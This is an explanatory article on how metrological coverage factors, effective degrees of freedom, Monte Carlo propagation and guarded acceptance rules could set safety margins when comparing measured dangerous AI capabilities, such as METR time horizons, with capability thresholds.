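# Choosing coverage factors and confidence levels for catastrophic AI capability thresholds

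## What is a coverage factor, and what would it do at an AI capability threshold?

In metrology, the science of measurement, a coverage factor (k) is the number that laboratories multiply by a result's standard uncertainty to get an interval that probably contains the true value. They usually choose k = 2, which gives an interval with about a 95% chance of containing it if the errors roughly follow a normal distribution and the laboratory knows its standard uncertainty well.

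AI developers and regulators face a related problem when they measure how capable a model is at something dangerous, such as helping with cyberattacks, and compare the result with a threshold above which stronger safeguards must apply. The measurement is uncertain, and wrongly concluding that the model is below the threshold could be catastrophic. A coverage factor of 2 is not clearly large enough to guard against that error.

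### The parts of a measurement result

The vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which seven international organisations set up in 1997. The core text is the JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known as the GUM. It starts with the measurand, the quantity one intends to measure. The measurand must be defined completely enough to have only one value at the required accuracy. The GUM's example is a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for measuring to the nearest millimetre, but measuring to the micrometre requires a definition that also specifies the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length varies slightly with both.

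Standard uncertainty, written u, is uncertainty expressed as one standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates it from the statistics of repeated observations, while a Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate, a handbook or general experience. The type identifies the source of the number, not its quality or the kind of error behind it.

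JCGM illustrates Type A and Type B uncertainty with a voltage measurement. Repeated readings on a digital voltmeter average 0.928571 V, with a Type A standard uncertainty of 12 µV (microvolts, or millionths of a volt). A fault that shifts every reading equally doesn't affect their scatter, so a second component comes from the manufacturer's specification. It limits the error to 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the meter's 1 V range, or about ±15 µV. With no reason to favour any value within those limits, JCGM treats them all as equally likely. The standard deviation of such a flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, so the Type B component is 15/√3 ≈ 8.7 µV.

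The two components are independent, so their squares add, and the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(12² + 8.7²) ≈ 15 µV.

The expanded uncertainty U is the standard uncertainty u multiplied by the coverage factor k. With k = 2, the result is 0.928571 V ± 30 µV, an interval from 0.928541 to 0.928601 V. With k = 3, the uncertainty is ± 45 µV. The probability that the interval contains the true value, called the coverage probability, is about 95% for k = 2 and over 99% for k = 3.

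As JCGM points out, multiplying u by a constant, whether 2 or 3, only presents the same information in another form. The percentages also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution and on how well one knows u, which metrologists express as its effective degrees of freedom.

### Why only the upper end counts

A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 5% of the probability. If the distribution is symmetric, 2.5% lies below the interval and 2.5% above it.

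Suppose the voltage in the example feeds a component that burns out above 0.928610 V. A true voltage far below the reading does the component no harm, so the 2.5% probability that the true value lies below the interval is irrelevant, and only the 2.5% probability that it lies above is a risk. The figure to quote is therefore the one-sided level, the probability that the true value lies below an upper bound. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% upper bound. For a normal distribution, two-sided and one-sided levels compare as follows.

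| k | Two-sided coverage probability | Probability above the upper end | One-sided level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 1.96 | 95% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2.58 | 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.135% | 99.865% |

A rule that requires "95% confidence" of being under a limit could mean k = 1.64 if the confidence level is one-sided or k = 1.96 if it is two-sided, and the one-sided reading allows twice the risk of exceeding the limit. A rule for AI models would have to specify whether the confidence level is one-sided or two-sided.

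In the voltage example, the reading passes at k = 2, where the upper end of the interval is 0.928601 V, below the burn-out point, but fails at k = 3, where the upper end is 0.928616 V, above it. The burn-out point is 39 µV, or 2.6 standard uncertainties, above the reading. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the true voltage exceeds it is about 0.5%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what else would be damaged if the component burned out, which we can't learn by improving the voltmeter.

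### Confidence in a procedure and probability of a fact

The phrase "95% confidence" has two meanings. In the strict (frequentist) sense, it means that if one repeated the whole measurement many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It does not give the probability that any particular interval contains that value. JCGM restricts the term "confidence level" to this sense, which requires, among other things, that every component of uncertainty come from a Type A evaluation. For the GUM's own intervals, JCGM uses "level of confidence" or "coverage probability" to mean the share of a probability distribution that the interval encloses. That distribution describes what one knows about the measurand, and with Type B components it is partly a matter of judgement.

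With normal errors, a known u and little other information, the two readings give the same number. In other cases they can give very different numbers. Suppose a test passes a model when a one-sided 97.5% upper bound falls below the threshold, and it is applied to 200 models, 100 just over the threshold and 100 far below it. On average, two or three of the first group pass by chance and practically all of the second group pass, so about 2% of the passes are wrong. If instead 190 models are just over the threshold and 10 are far below it, about five of the 190 pass wrongly, alongside the 10 that should pass. About a third of the passes are then wrong, although the procedure's confidence level is still 97.5%.

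The second reading is the right one for a decision about a particular model. The evaluator has to weigh the harm of a mistake by its probability given everything known about that model, and a long-run success rate over hypothetical repetitions does not provide that probability. The second reading also requires someone to defend the other information used, such as how capable similar models have turned out to be. Reporting a confidence interval avoids that argument, but anyone who then acts on the interval as if it were a probability has made an unstated assumption about that information.

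### The threshold and the two errors

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes risk assessment as partly about finding out whether risks "cross thresholds that demand specific action". Developers often define such thresholds through measurable indicators, such as model evaluations.

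Metrologists already have a framework for this kind of comparison, called conformity assessment. They use it to decide, from an imperfect measurement, whether an item such as a gauge block or a blood sample meets the tolerance limit in its specification. A capability threshold corresponds to an upper tolerance limit. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the GUM documents, lists the conditions under which the framework applies: the item has a single measurand defined in sufficient detail, there are one or two tolerance limits, and the result is reported with its uncertainty in GUM form. AI evaluations can easily meet the second condition, but the first and third take more work.

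An evaluator can wrongly treat a model as below the threshold (a false acceptance) or as above it (a false rejection). Metrologists call the chance of a false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the consumer ends up with the faulty item. With AI, the people exposed may never have used the model. The chance of a false rejection is the producer's risk, because it mostly harms the developer, through delay and needless safeguards. If an evaluator passes a model only when y + ku is below the threshold, where y is the estimate, raising k makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common. The gap this rule leaves between the threshold and the highest passing estimate is called a guard band.

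JCGM also distinguishes the risk for a single item from the average risk over many nominally identical ones. A maker of gauge blocks can reasonably use the average, but a laboratory with one new frontier model has a single item, and if a false acceptance is catastrophic, there may not be many more to average over.

### The 50% time horizon

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs the model on a suite of mostly software tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

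The 50% here is part of the definition of the measurand, as the temperature is for the steel bar. It doesn't express uncertainty about the result, and a 50% time horizon could be known almost exactly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because that would take many more tasks and be much more sensitive to faulty ones. The choice of success rate at a danger threshold is separate from the choice of k, and a model that usually fails may still be good enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

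*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 54 hours above the estimate and the lower end is less than 7 hours below it, so the symmetric form y ± ku does not fit directly. Taking logarithms makes the interval less lopsided, but the upper end is still 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. With a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, the estimate would be well below the threshold and the upper end well above it.

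Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks, the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark, and the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In GUM terms, those guesses call for a Type B uncertainty component, which rerunning the model would not shrink. From May 2026, METR's page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite, and most of the Opus 4.6 interval lies above 16 hours.

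The measurand also changes when the task suite does. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. A further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help at the top of the range, but a threshold of "40 hours" means little unless the suite is specified, just as a length in micrometres does without a temperature.

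Equal multiples of task time also don't correspond to equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An uncertainty of "a factor of two" thus covers a wider range of capability in some parts of the scale than in others.

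### The case for metrology in AI evaluation

The complaint that AI evaluation lacks a science of measurement is fairly common. Keller, Steed and Bergman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured and that some benchmark results lack error bars. The US government's AI Action Plan gives NIST the lead in developing a science of measuring and evaluating AI models.

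How far these methods apply to AI is debatable. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists ways in which AI capability differs from a length or a temperature: it has many overlapping attributes, it changes with further training, it varies with context, and one can only infer it from indirect signs such as test scores. Perrier draws on psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, as well as metrology. These difficulties are real, but most of them concern the definition of the measurand and the size of u, and the GUM covers both. JCGM has also widened its account of measurement to include computational processes and virtual objects, so a benchmark run on a language model could plausibly count as a measurement.

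Song and colleagues write that better metrology would reduce uncertainty and "the need for large safety margins". In the notation above, the margin is ku, and metrology affects u. It may well increase u at first, because careful accounting reveals unrecognised effects that were already adding to the error of a result but were missing from its stated uncertainty.

An evaluator who has an estimate, its uncertainty and a threshold still has to choose the coverage factor, k, to set the margin. JCGM expressly leaves that choice to others. The GUM's scope excludes whether "a certain course of action may be safely undertaken", and a note in its section on coverage factors warns against confusing an evaluation of uncertainty with the setting of a safety limit. JCGM says k is usually between 2 and 3, allows values outside that range for special applications, and advises whoever chooses k to know fully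 how the result will be used.

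## How is a coverage factor calculated from limited data?

Once an evaluator has chosen a coverage probability, the coverage factor k depends on how well they know the standard uncertainty, u. If u comes from five readings, it can be far too small because the five happened to agree, so k has to be larger than the normal distribution implies. Kirkup and Frenkel (2010), in *The t-distribution and Welch–Satterthwaite formula*, write that the uncertainty of a measured value is usually based on fewer than 20 degrees of freedom, and sometimes on fewer than 10.

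The degrees of freedom of a standard uncertainty are the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate it. For the mean of n readings, there are n − 1, because estimating the mean uses up one. For a curve with m parameters fitted to n points, there are n − m. Even with 30 readings of a normally distributed quantity, the standard uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 13%, according to JCGM.

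### The four steps

The GUM and Technical Note 1297, from NIST, give the same procedure.

1. Obtain the estimate y and its combined standard uncertainty u.
2. Calculate the effective degrees of freedom, ν_eff, from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

   ν_eff = u⁴ / Σ (uᵢ⁴ / νᵢ)

3. Look up the t-factor for the chosen coverage probability and ν_eff. If ν_eff is not a whole number, interpolate or round down.
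4. Set k equal to the t-factor and calculate U = ku.

In the formula, uᵢ is the contribution of input i to the combined uncertainty u. It equals the input's standard uncertainty multiplied by a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that input. νᵢ (the Greek letter nu) is the degrees of freedom of that contribution, and Σ means a sum over all inputs. The combined uncertainty comes from u² = Σ uᵢ², as in the voltmeter example.

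The t-factor comes from the t-distribution, which describes the error of a normally distributed estimate when that error is divided by an estimated u instead of the true one. The t-distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when there are few degrees of freedom. The last column below gives the actual risk that the true value exceeds the upper bound if an evaluator instead uses 3.09, the normal factor for a one-sided level of 99.9%.

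| Degrees of freedom | k for 95%, two-sided | k for 99.9%, one-sided | Risk above the bound with k = 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 22.33 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 2.78 | 7.17 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 2.26 | 4.30 | 0.65% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.39 | 0.2% |
| Infinite | 1.96 | 3.09 | 0.1% |

NIST's example has 8 degrees of freedom, for which the 95% factor is 2.3 rather than 2. Using 2 would give an interval with about 92% coverage, which is a tolerable error for most purposes. Ignoring the degrees of freedom is much more serious at 99.9%, where having only 4 makes the risk of exceeding the bound 18 times the stated risk.

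### Where the formula comes from

The idea goes back to a 1938 paper by the statistician B. L. Welch on comparing two groups with unequal variances. F. E. Satterthwaite generalised it in 1941 and 1946 (Bailly, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Gamma-Stein Bounds for Satterthwaite's Approximation*), and Welch returned to the problem in 1947.

Suppose a laboratory estimates the true variance σᵢ² of one contribution by sᵢ², from normally distributed readings with νᵢ degrees of freedom. Then νᵢsᵢ²/σᵢ² follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of νᵢ squared standard normal variables. Its mean is νᵢ and its variance is 2νᵢ, so the variance of the estimate is

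Var(sᵢ²) = 2σᵢ⁴/νᵢ.

If the estimates are independent, the variance of their sum is Σ 2σᵢ⁴/νᵢ. The exact distribution of that sum is awkward to work with. Satterthwaite's approximation replaces it with a single scaled chi-squared variable that has the same mean, σ² = Σσᵢ², and the same variance. A single variance estimate with ν_eff degrees of freedom has variance 2σ⁴/ν_eff, so

2σ⁴/ν_eff = Σ 2σᵢ⁴/νᵢ, which gives ν_eff = σ⁴ / Σ (σᵢ⁴/νᵢ).

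Nobody knows the true σᵢ, so the last step is to put the estimates uᵢ in their place.

The replacement is exact when σᵢ²/νᵢ is the same for every component, and nearly exact when one component accounts for almost all the uncertainty. Between these cases it is an approximation, and for most of its history users had little theory for judging its accuracy. In September 2026, Bailly and colleagues derived explicit bounds on the error in terms of how much the ratios σᵢ²/νᵢ differ from one another. These bounds apply to the distribution of the variance estimate and don't directly give the coverage of an interval that uses it.

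### A worked example with three components

JCGM's example is a quantity proportional to the product of three inputs, each the mean of repeated readings. For a product, the squared relative uncertainties of the inputs add up to the squared relative uncertainty of the result, so the whole calculation can be done in per cent.

| Input | Readings | νᵢ | uᵢ (%) | uᵢ² | uᵢ⁴/νᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
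| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.3249 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.6724 | 0.0323 |
| Sum | | | | 1.0598 | 0.0591 |

The combined standard uncertainty is √1.0598 ≈ 1.03%, and the effective degrees of freedom are 1.0598²/0.0591 ≈ 19. The 95% t-factor for 19 degrees of freedom is 2.09, so U = 2.09 × 1.03% ≈ 2.2%.

Now suppose input 3's standard uncertainty is still 0.82% but comes from 3 readings instead of 15. Its entry in the last column rises from 0.0323 to 0.2261, and ν_eff falls from 19 to 4.4, which rounds down to 4. The combined standard uncertainty stays at 1.03%, but the 95% expanded uncertainty rises from 2.2% to 2.9%, and the margin for a one-sided 99.9% bound doubles from 3.7% to 7.4%.

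Input 3 now supplies 63% of the combined variance but 89% of the sum in the formula's denominator, because that sum uses fourth powers. The three inputs have 15 degrees of freedom in total, but the result has fewer than 5. Even unlimited readings of inputs 1 and 2 would raise ν_eff only to 5, so an evaluator who wants a smaller k has to learn more about input 3.

### Components that rest on judgement

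A Type B component has no sample size, so someone has to assign its degrees of freedom. NIST's convention is to treat them as infinite, which means treating the component's u as exactly known. NIST does this because people who set limits for a Type B component usually choose them so that the true value is extremely unlikely to lie outside. In that case, u is more likely to be too large than too small, and no further allowance is necessary. The convention assumes that people set limits this way, and NIST refers to the GUM for cases where they don't.

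The GUM's alternative starts from a judgement of how reliable u is. For a Type A component, the relative uncertainty of u is about 1/√(2ν). Solving for ν gives

ν = ½ (Δu/u)⁻²,

where Δu/u is the relative uncertainty of u. JCGM applies this formula to judged components as well. If an expert thinks their u is good to about 10%, it gets 50 degrees of freedom. At 25% it gets 8, and at 50% only 2.

JCGM uses the rule in an example about calibrating a 50 mm gauge block. The temperature difference between the block and the reference standard contributes 16.6 nm (nanometres) to a combined uncertainty of 32 nm, and JCGM considers the 16.6 nm reliable only to 50%. This component accounts for about a quarter of the variance but nearly two thirds of the denominator in the formula for effective degrees of freedom (ν_eff), which come to 16. The 99% two-sided factor is then 2.92, and U is 93 nm. If JCGM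 had treated the component's uncertainty as exactly known, ν_eff would have been 45 and U about 86 nm. The difference is only about 8% because the calibration of the reference standard contributes a larger uncertainty that is better known.

The convention matters far more when the judged (Type B) component dominates. In the hypothetical case below, the Type A component is 1 unit with 9 degrees of freedom and the Type B component is 2 units, so u = √5 ≈ 2.24 units throughout.

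| Judged reliability of the Type B component | Its degrees of freedom | ν_eff | Margin at 95%, two-sided | Margin at 99.9%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (NIST's convention) | Infinite | 225 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 8 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 22.8 |

The three treatments differ by a factor of 1.6 at 95% and by a factor of more than 3 at 99.9%. The difference comes entirely from how accurate an expert thinks their own estimate is, and few experts could say with confidence whether it is accurate to within 25% or 50%. NIST's convention avoids the question, but it is only safe if there is reason to think the original limits were generous. Such a reason would be hard to find for estimates like the guessed human task times in METR's suite.

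The formula is also less well justified for judged components, because its derivation is based on repeated sampling. Willink and Hall (2013), in *An extension to GUM methodology*, consider the formula most appropriate when the dominant components come from Type A evaluations. A judged u doesn't vary from sample to sample according to a chi-squared distribution, so assigning 2 degrees of freedom to a judgement good to 50% is an analogy.

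### How far to trust the approximation

NIST warns against treating the procedure as rigorous, because users extend it to situations in which its validity "has yet to be fully investigated". According to JCGM, the t-distribution requires a normal distribution for the measurand, independence between y and u, and a chi-squared distribution for u². The effective degrees of freedom address only the chi-squared requirement.

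If the distribution is not normal, the interval can be too wide as well as too narrow. If one component dominates and has a flat distribution with known limits ±a, its standard uncertainty is a/√3. A factor of 1.96 then puts the end of the interval at 1.13a and a factor of 3.09 puts it at 1.78a, both beyond the values the evaluator considers possible. JCGM recommends treating such cases individually. Tails heavier than the t-distribution's make the interval too narrow and need separate treatment.

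The inputs also have to be independent. Willink and Hall note that the GUM has no method for calculating degrees of freedom when the errors in the inputs are related, and they supply one for some common cases. Unrecognised dependence is a worse problem than a slightly wrong ν_eff because it also affects u. Two components of 1 unit each combine to 1.4 units if they are independent, but to 2 units if their errors are perfectly correlated. Dependence among repeated readings is just as misleading, because 30 readings that share the same instrument drift don't provide 29 degrees of freedom about that drift.

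When the assumptions do hold, the formula tends to underestimate the degrees of freedom. von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, traces the bias to the substitution of s⁴ for σ⁴, since the average of s⁴ is larger than σ⁴ by a factor of (ν + 2)/ν. He simulated sums of equal components, for which the right answer is known. With two components of 4 degrees of freedom each, the right answer is 8 and the formula gave 6.8 on average. With four such components it gave 12.4 instead of 16. His corrected formula is

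ν_eff = u⁴ / Σ [uᵢ⁴ / (νᵢ + 2)] − 2,

which gave 8.3 and 16.6 in the same two cases.

Underestimating ν_eff makes k too large, so the correction narrows the intervals. In the three-component example with only 3 readings of input 3, it raises ν_eff from 4.4 to 6.6 and lowers the one-sided 99.9% factor from 7.17 to 5.21, a large reduction in a safety margin. Von Davier's simulation tables support the correction using average degrees of freedom, which don't measure how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

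Most evidence on actual coverage comes from Welch's t-test, which uses the formula with two components to compare the means of two groups. If the test raises false alarms at its stated rate, the corresponding interval has its stated coverage. The false alarm rate generally stays close to its stated value, for reasons Derrick and White explain in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*. *The Behrens-Fisher Problem with Covariates and Baseline Adjustments* (2018) describes control of that rate as very good for roughly symmetric data, even with unequal group sizes and variances, but for skewed data it depends on the distribution's shape. For very small samples, however, Adusah and Brooks (2011) report too many false alarms even when all the test's assumptions hold, in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test*.

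A simple case suggests that the shortfall is much worse at high levels. Suppose one component is estimated from three normally distributed readings, so it has 2 degrees of freedom, and another has the same true size but its u is known exactly. Numerical integration over all possible sets of readings shows that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 94% of the time, which hardly matters. But the true value exceeds a nominal 99.9% upper bound about 0.26% of the time, more than two and a half times the stated 0.1%. Nearly all the failures happen when the three readings agree closely by chance. The Type A component then looks small, so the combined u is too small. The formula for ν_eff also gives that component little weight, so ν_eff is high and k falls towards 3.09 just when it should be large.

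An interval calculated using the Welch-Satterthwaite formula can become narrower when one of the variances increases. O'Hagan, Cox and Wright (2022) credit the metrologist M. Ballico with showing this in 2000. In *Anomalous Behaviour of the Welch-Satterthwaite Approximation*, they prove that it can happen whenever one of the samples has fewer than seven readings. They consider the implications for metrology serious because small samples are common there.

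Adding a source of uncertainty to a measurement can reduce its calculated margin. Three readings with a standard uncertainty of 1 unit have 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a coverage factor of 4.30 and a margin of 4.30 units at a two-sided 95% level. Adding an independent component whose standard uncertainty is known to be exactly 1 unit raises the combined standard uncertainty (u) to 1.41 units and the effective degrees of freedom (ν_eff) to 8. The coverage factor then drops to 2.31 and the margin to 3.3 units. At a one-sided 99.9% level, the same change cuts the margin from 22.3 units to 6.4.

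A narrower interval can still reach its stated level of confidence in the long run. *Should (T1 − T2) Have Larger Uncertainty Than T1?* (2001), a conference paper in NIST's publication database, describes two laboratories that measure the same temperature. The intervals for both results and for their difference can all reach the stated level of confidence, even though the difference has a smaller uncertainty than one of the results. The very large factor for 2 degrees of freedom protects against three readings that agree by luck and make u almost zero. A known component keeps u from coming close to zero, so a smaller factor is enough. But at 99.9% the formula reduces the factor too much, as the calculation above shows. A safety rule is also hard to defend if an evaluator can pass a model by adding noise to the test.

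### Monte Carlo propagation

In 2008 JCGM published a supplement to the GUM with a different method. The evaluator assigns a probability distribution to each input, draws a random value from each distribution, and calculates the result from those values. After many repetitions, they sort the results. The mean is the estimate, the standard deviation is u, and the ends of the interval come directly from the sorted list, so the evaluator doesn't need effective degrees of freedom or a t-factor for the result.

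The method works under weaker conditions than the GUM's original one, so it can handle asymmetric distributions and curved relationships between inputs and result. It suits thresholds because the evaluator can read an upper bound directly from the list of draws. With a million draws, the 99.9% bound is the value that a thousand of them exceed. With ten thousand draws, only ten exceed it, so the bound is quite uncertain.

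An evaluator still has to specify which interval to use. JCGM allows either the interval that leaves out equal probability at each end or the shortest interval with the required coverage. In one of its examples, a skewed distribution, the shortest 95% interval leaves 0.6% of the probability below it and 4.4% above. If a threshold rule accepted any 95% interval, an evaluator in this example could choose the shortest one and have a 4.4% risk that the true value is above the interval, instead of 2.5%.

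For an input known only from a few normally distributed readings, the supplement assigns a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of readings. The results can differ greatly from those from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. The table shows the results of both methods for two components, each with a standard uncertainty of 1 unit. One component is estimated from three readings, and the other is normally distributed with an exactly known uncertainty.

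| Method | Margin at 95%, two-sided | Margin at 99.9%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Welch–Satterthwaite | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Monte Carlo | 4.6 | 22.4 |

As expected, the extra noise makes the Monte Carlo margins slightly larger than the 4.30 and 22.3 units for the three readings alone. In this example, the Welch–Satterthwaite formula is not cautious enough. The Monte Carlo method is too cautious, because over many repetitions the true value would exceed its 99.9% bound much less than 0.1% of the time.

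Willink and White criticize that caution in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*. They calculate that when a result combines many inputs with four readings each, the supplement's intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as the classical ones, which already contain the true value 95% of the time. They also object that u can be undefined. A t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has no finite standard deviation, and one with 1 degree of freedom has no mean either. A single input measured only twice therefore leaves the whole result without a standard uncertainty, however little that input matters. The ends of the interval still exist, so this is less of a problem for someone who only needs an upper bound.

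They make a more fundamental criticism of how the method treats curved relationships. Suppose the measurand is X₁² + X₂², the true values of X₁ and X₂ are both 10, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value of the measurand less than 90% of the time. If the measurand is √(X₁² + X₂²) and the true values of X₁ and X₂ are both close to zero, the interval misses every time. This happens because the simulation adds noise to readings that already contain noise, and squaring turns all of it into an upward shift. That shift is on the safe side at an upper threshold, but the error would be on the unsafe side for a measurand that decreases as the squares grow.

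Willink and White conclude that metrologists should insist on proven long-run success rates and keep the classical methods. Their argument is strong for routine calibration but weaker for a decision about a single model, because the Monte Carlo method is at least designed to estimate the probability that such a decision needs. However, its result is only as reliable as the input distributions. The 22.4 units above follow from assuming that the evaluator had no idea, before taking the three readings, how much they would scatter, which is true of hardly any evaluator.

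In *Bayesian Alternative to the Guide's Use of the Welch-Satterthwaite Formula*, Kacker proposes using a normal distribution with a suitably enlarged standard deviation. This kind of substitution can work very well at 95%. With 4 degrees of freedom, a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the t-distribution gives a two-sided 95% factor of 2.77, compared with 2.78 for the t-distribution. At a one-sided 99.9% level, however, it gives 4.37, compared with 7.17 for the t-distribution. A method that is accurate at 95%, where people usually check it, can therefore be far off in the tail.

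Using prior knowledge of the scatter is the most effective way to reduce these differences. In JCGM's gauge-block example, the laboratory takes only five readings of the new block, which would give 4 degrees of freedom. It instead uses the standard deviation from 25 earlier comparisons of similar blocks, which gives 24. At a one-sided 99.9% level, this reduces the coverage factor from 7.17 to 3.47, provided the new block's readings scatter in the same way as the earlier ones.

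## Why does calibration use a factor of 2, and what risk does that leave?

Calibration laboratories use a coverage factor of 2 mainly for consistency with one another. NIST reports its results with k = 2 "by convention", to match international practice, and allows other values only for specific applications with established and documented requirements. It gives the example of a laboratory that has few degrees of freedom and needs a larger t-factor to state an interval with close to 95% confidence. NIST's policy doesn't base the 2 on how much harm an error would do.

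Calibration laboratories could instead choose a probability first and calculate the coverage factor k from it. NIST says this is difficult in practice because it requires detailed knowledge of the probability distribution of every input. A fixed factor of 2 avoids this problem. It also lets readers divide the expanded uncertainty U by 2 to recover the standard uncertainty u, then multiply u by whatever factor their own decision requires.

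### Why the convention suits routine calibration

A laboratory calibrates many similar instruments, so it can plan for a small share of wrong results. The losses from one wrong result are usually moderate and recoverable, and later checks can catch the error. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes customers who track how often each model of instrument passes calibration and use that rate to adjust the time between calibrations. Using the same coverage factor also makes certificates from different laboratories easy to compare.

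For most calibrations, the laboratory can report the result and its uncertainty without declaring a pass or fail, and the customer decides whether the result is good enough, according to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service.

Comparability is the only one of these reasons that clearly applies to a single frontier model near a capability threshold. In that case, a false acceptance may cause irreversible harm, and the next evaluation may come too late to prevent it.

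### The probability of being below a limit

JCGM published a separate guide to pass-or-fail decisions, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, in 2012. For a single upper tolerance limit T, an estimate y and a standard uncertainty u, the probability that the item conforms is

p = Φ((T − y)/u),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The formula assumes that a normal distribution describes what the evaluator knows about the measurand after the measurement.

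One of JCGM's examples of an upper limit is a regulation that allows at most 10 nanograms (ng) of mercury per litre of waste water. The last column below applies the formula to that limit, with a hypothetical standard uncertainty of 0.5 ng/L.

| Probability of conforming | Risk of exceeding the limit | (T − y)/u | Highest passing reading (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.28 | 9.4 |
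| 95% | 5% | 1.64 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.33 | 8.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 8.5 |

Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts the risk by a factor of 50 but less than doubles the margin. This result relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution, and the GUM warns that levels of 99% and above are hard to justify for that reason.

### Simple acceptance

The simplest decision rule is to pass any item whose measured value is within the tolerance. JCGM calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the consumer share the consequences of wrong decisions. If the mercury reading is exactly at the 10 ng/L limit, the sample passes despite a 50% chance that its true concentration is higher.

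Laboratories usually combine simple acceptance with a cap on the uncertainty. In legal metrology, for example, inspectors have accepted a measuring instrument if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and the expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of that maximum. UKAS doesn't consider simple acceptance valid without some such condition.

Capping the measurement uncertainty, u, narrows the range of readings that carry a high risk of being over the limit, but a reading exactly at the 10 ng/L limit still has a 50% chance of being over it. With u = 0.5 ng/L, readings between about 9.2 and 10 ng/L have more than a 5% chance of being over the limit. With u = 0.1 ng/L, that range starts at about 9.84 ng/L. Anyone who compares a model's estimated capability with a threshold without allowing a margin is using simple acceptance.

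### Guarded acceptance

To reduce the risk of false acceptance, an evaluator can set the acceptance limit A below the tolerance limit:

A = T − w, with w = rU = 2ru.

Here w is the width of the guard band, U is the expanded uncertainty for k = 2, and r is a multiplier that the evaluator chooses. JCGM describes r = 1 as a common choice. With r = 1, the guard band is 2u wide, so an item measured exactly at the acceptance limit is two standard uncertainties below the tolerance limit. Since Φ(2) is 97.7%, the chance that the item's true value is over the tolerance limit is 2.3%. This is the maximum risk for any accepted item, because lower readings carry less risk. An item measured one standard uncertainty lower has a risk of about 0.13%.

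ILAC lists several guard bands with the highest risk of false acceptance for each, assuming a single limit and a normal distribution.

| Guard band w | Equivalent k | Highest risk of false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple acceptance) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.83U | 1.66 | 5% |
| U | 2 | 2.5% |
| 1.5U | 3 | 0.16% |
| 3U | 6 | 1 in a million |

ILAC's figures are rounded upper bounds. For k = 6, a normal distribution would give a risk of about one in a billion, which is a thousandth of ILAC's figure. No laboratory could check either number with a few dozen readings.

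The rule with w = 2u, which JCGM quotes, was for years the default in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts. The standard's third edition, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which ISO confirmed as current in 2023, replaced the default of k = 2 with a 95% probability of conforming. For a single upper limit, the new default needs a guard band of only 1.64u and allows a risk of up to 5%, more than twice the old maximum.

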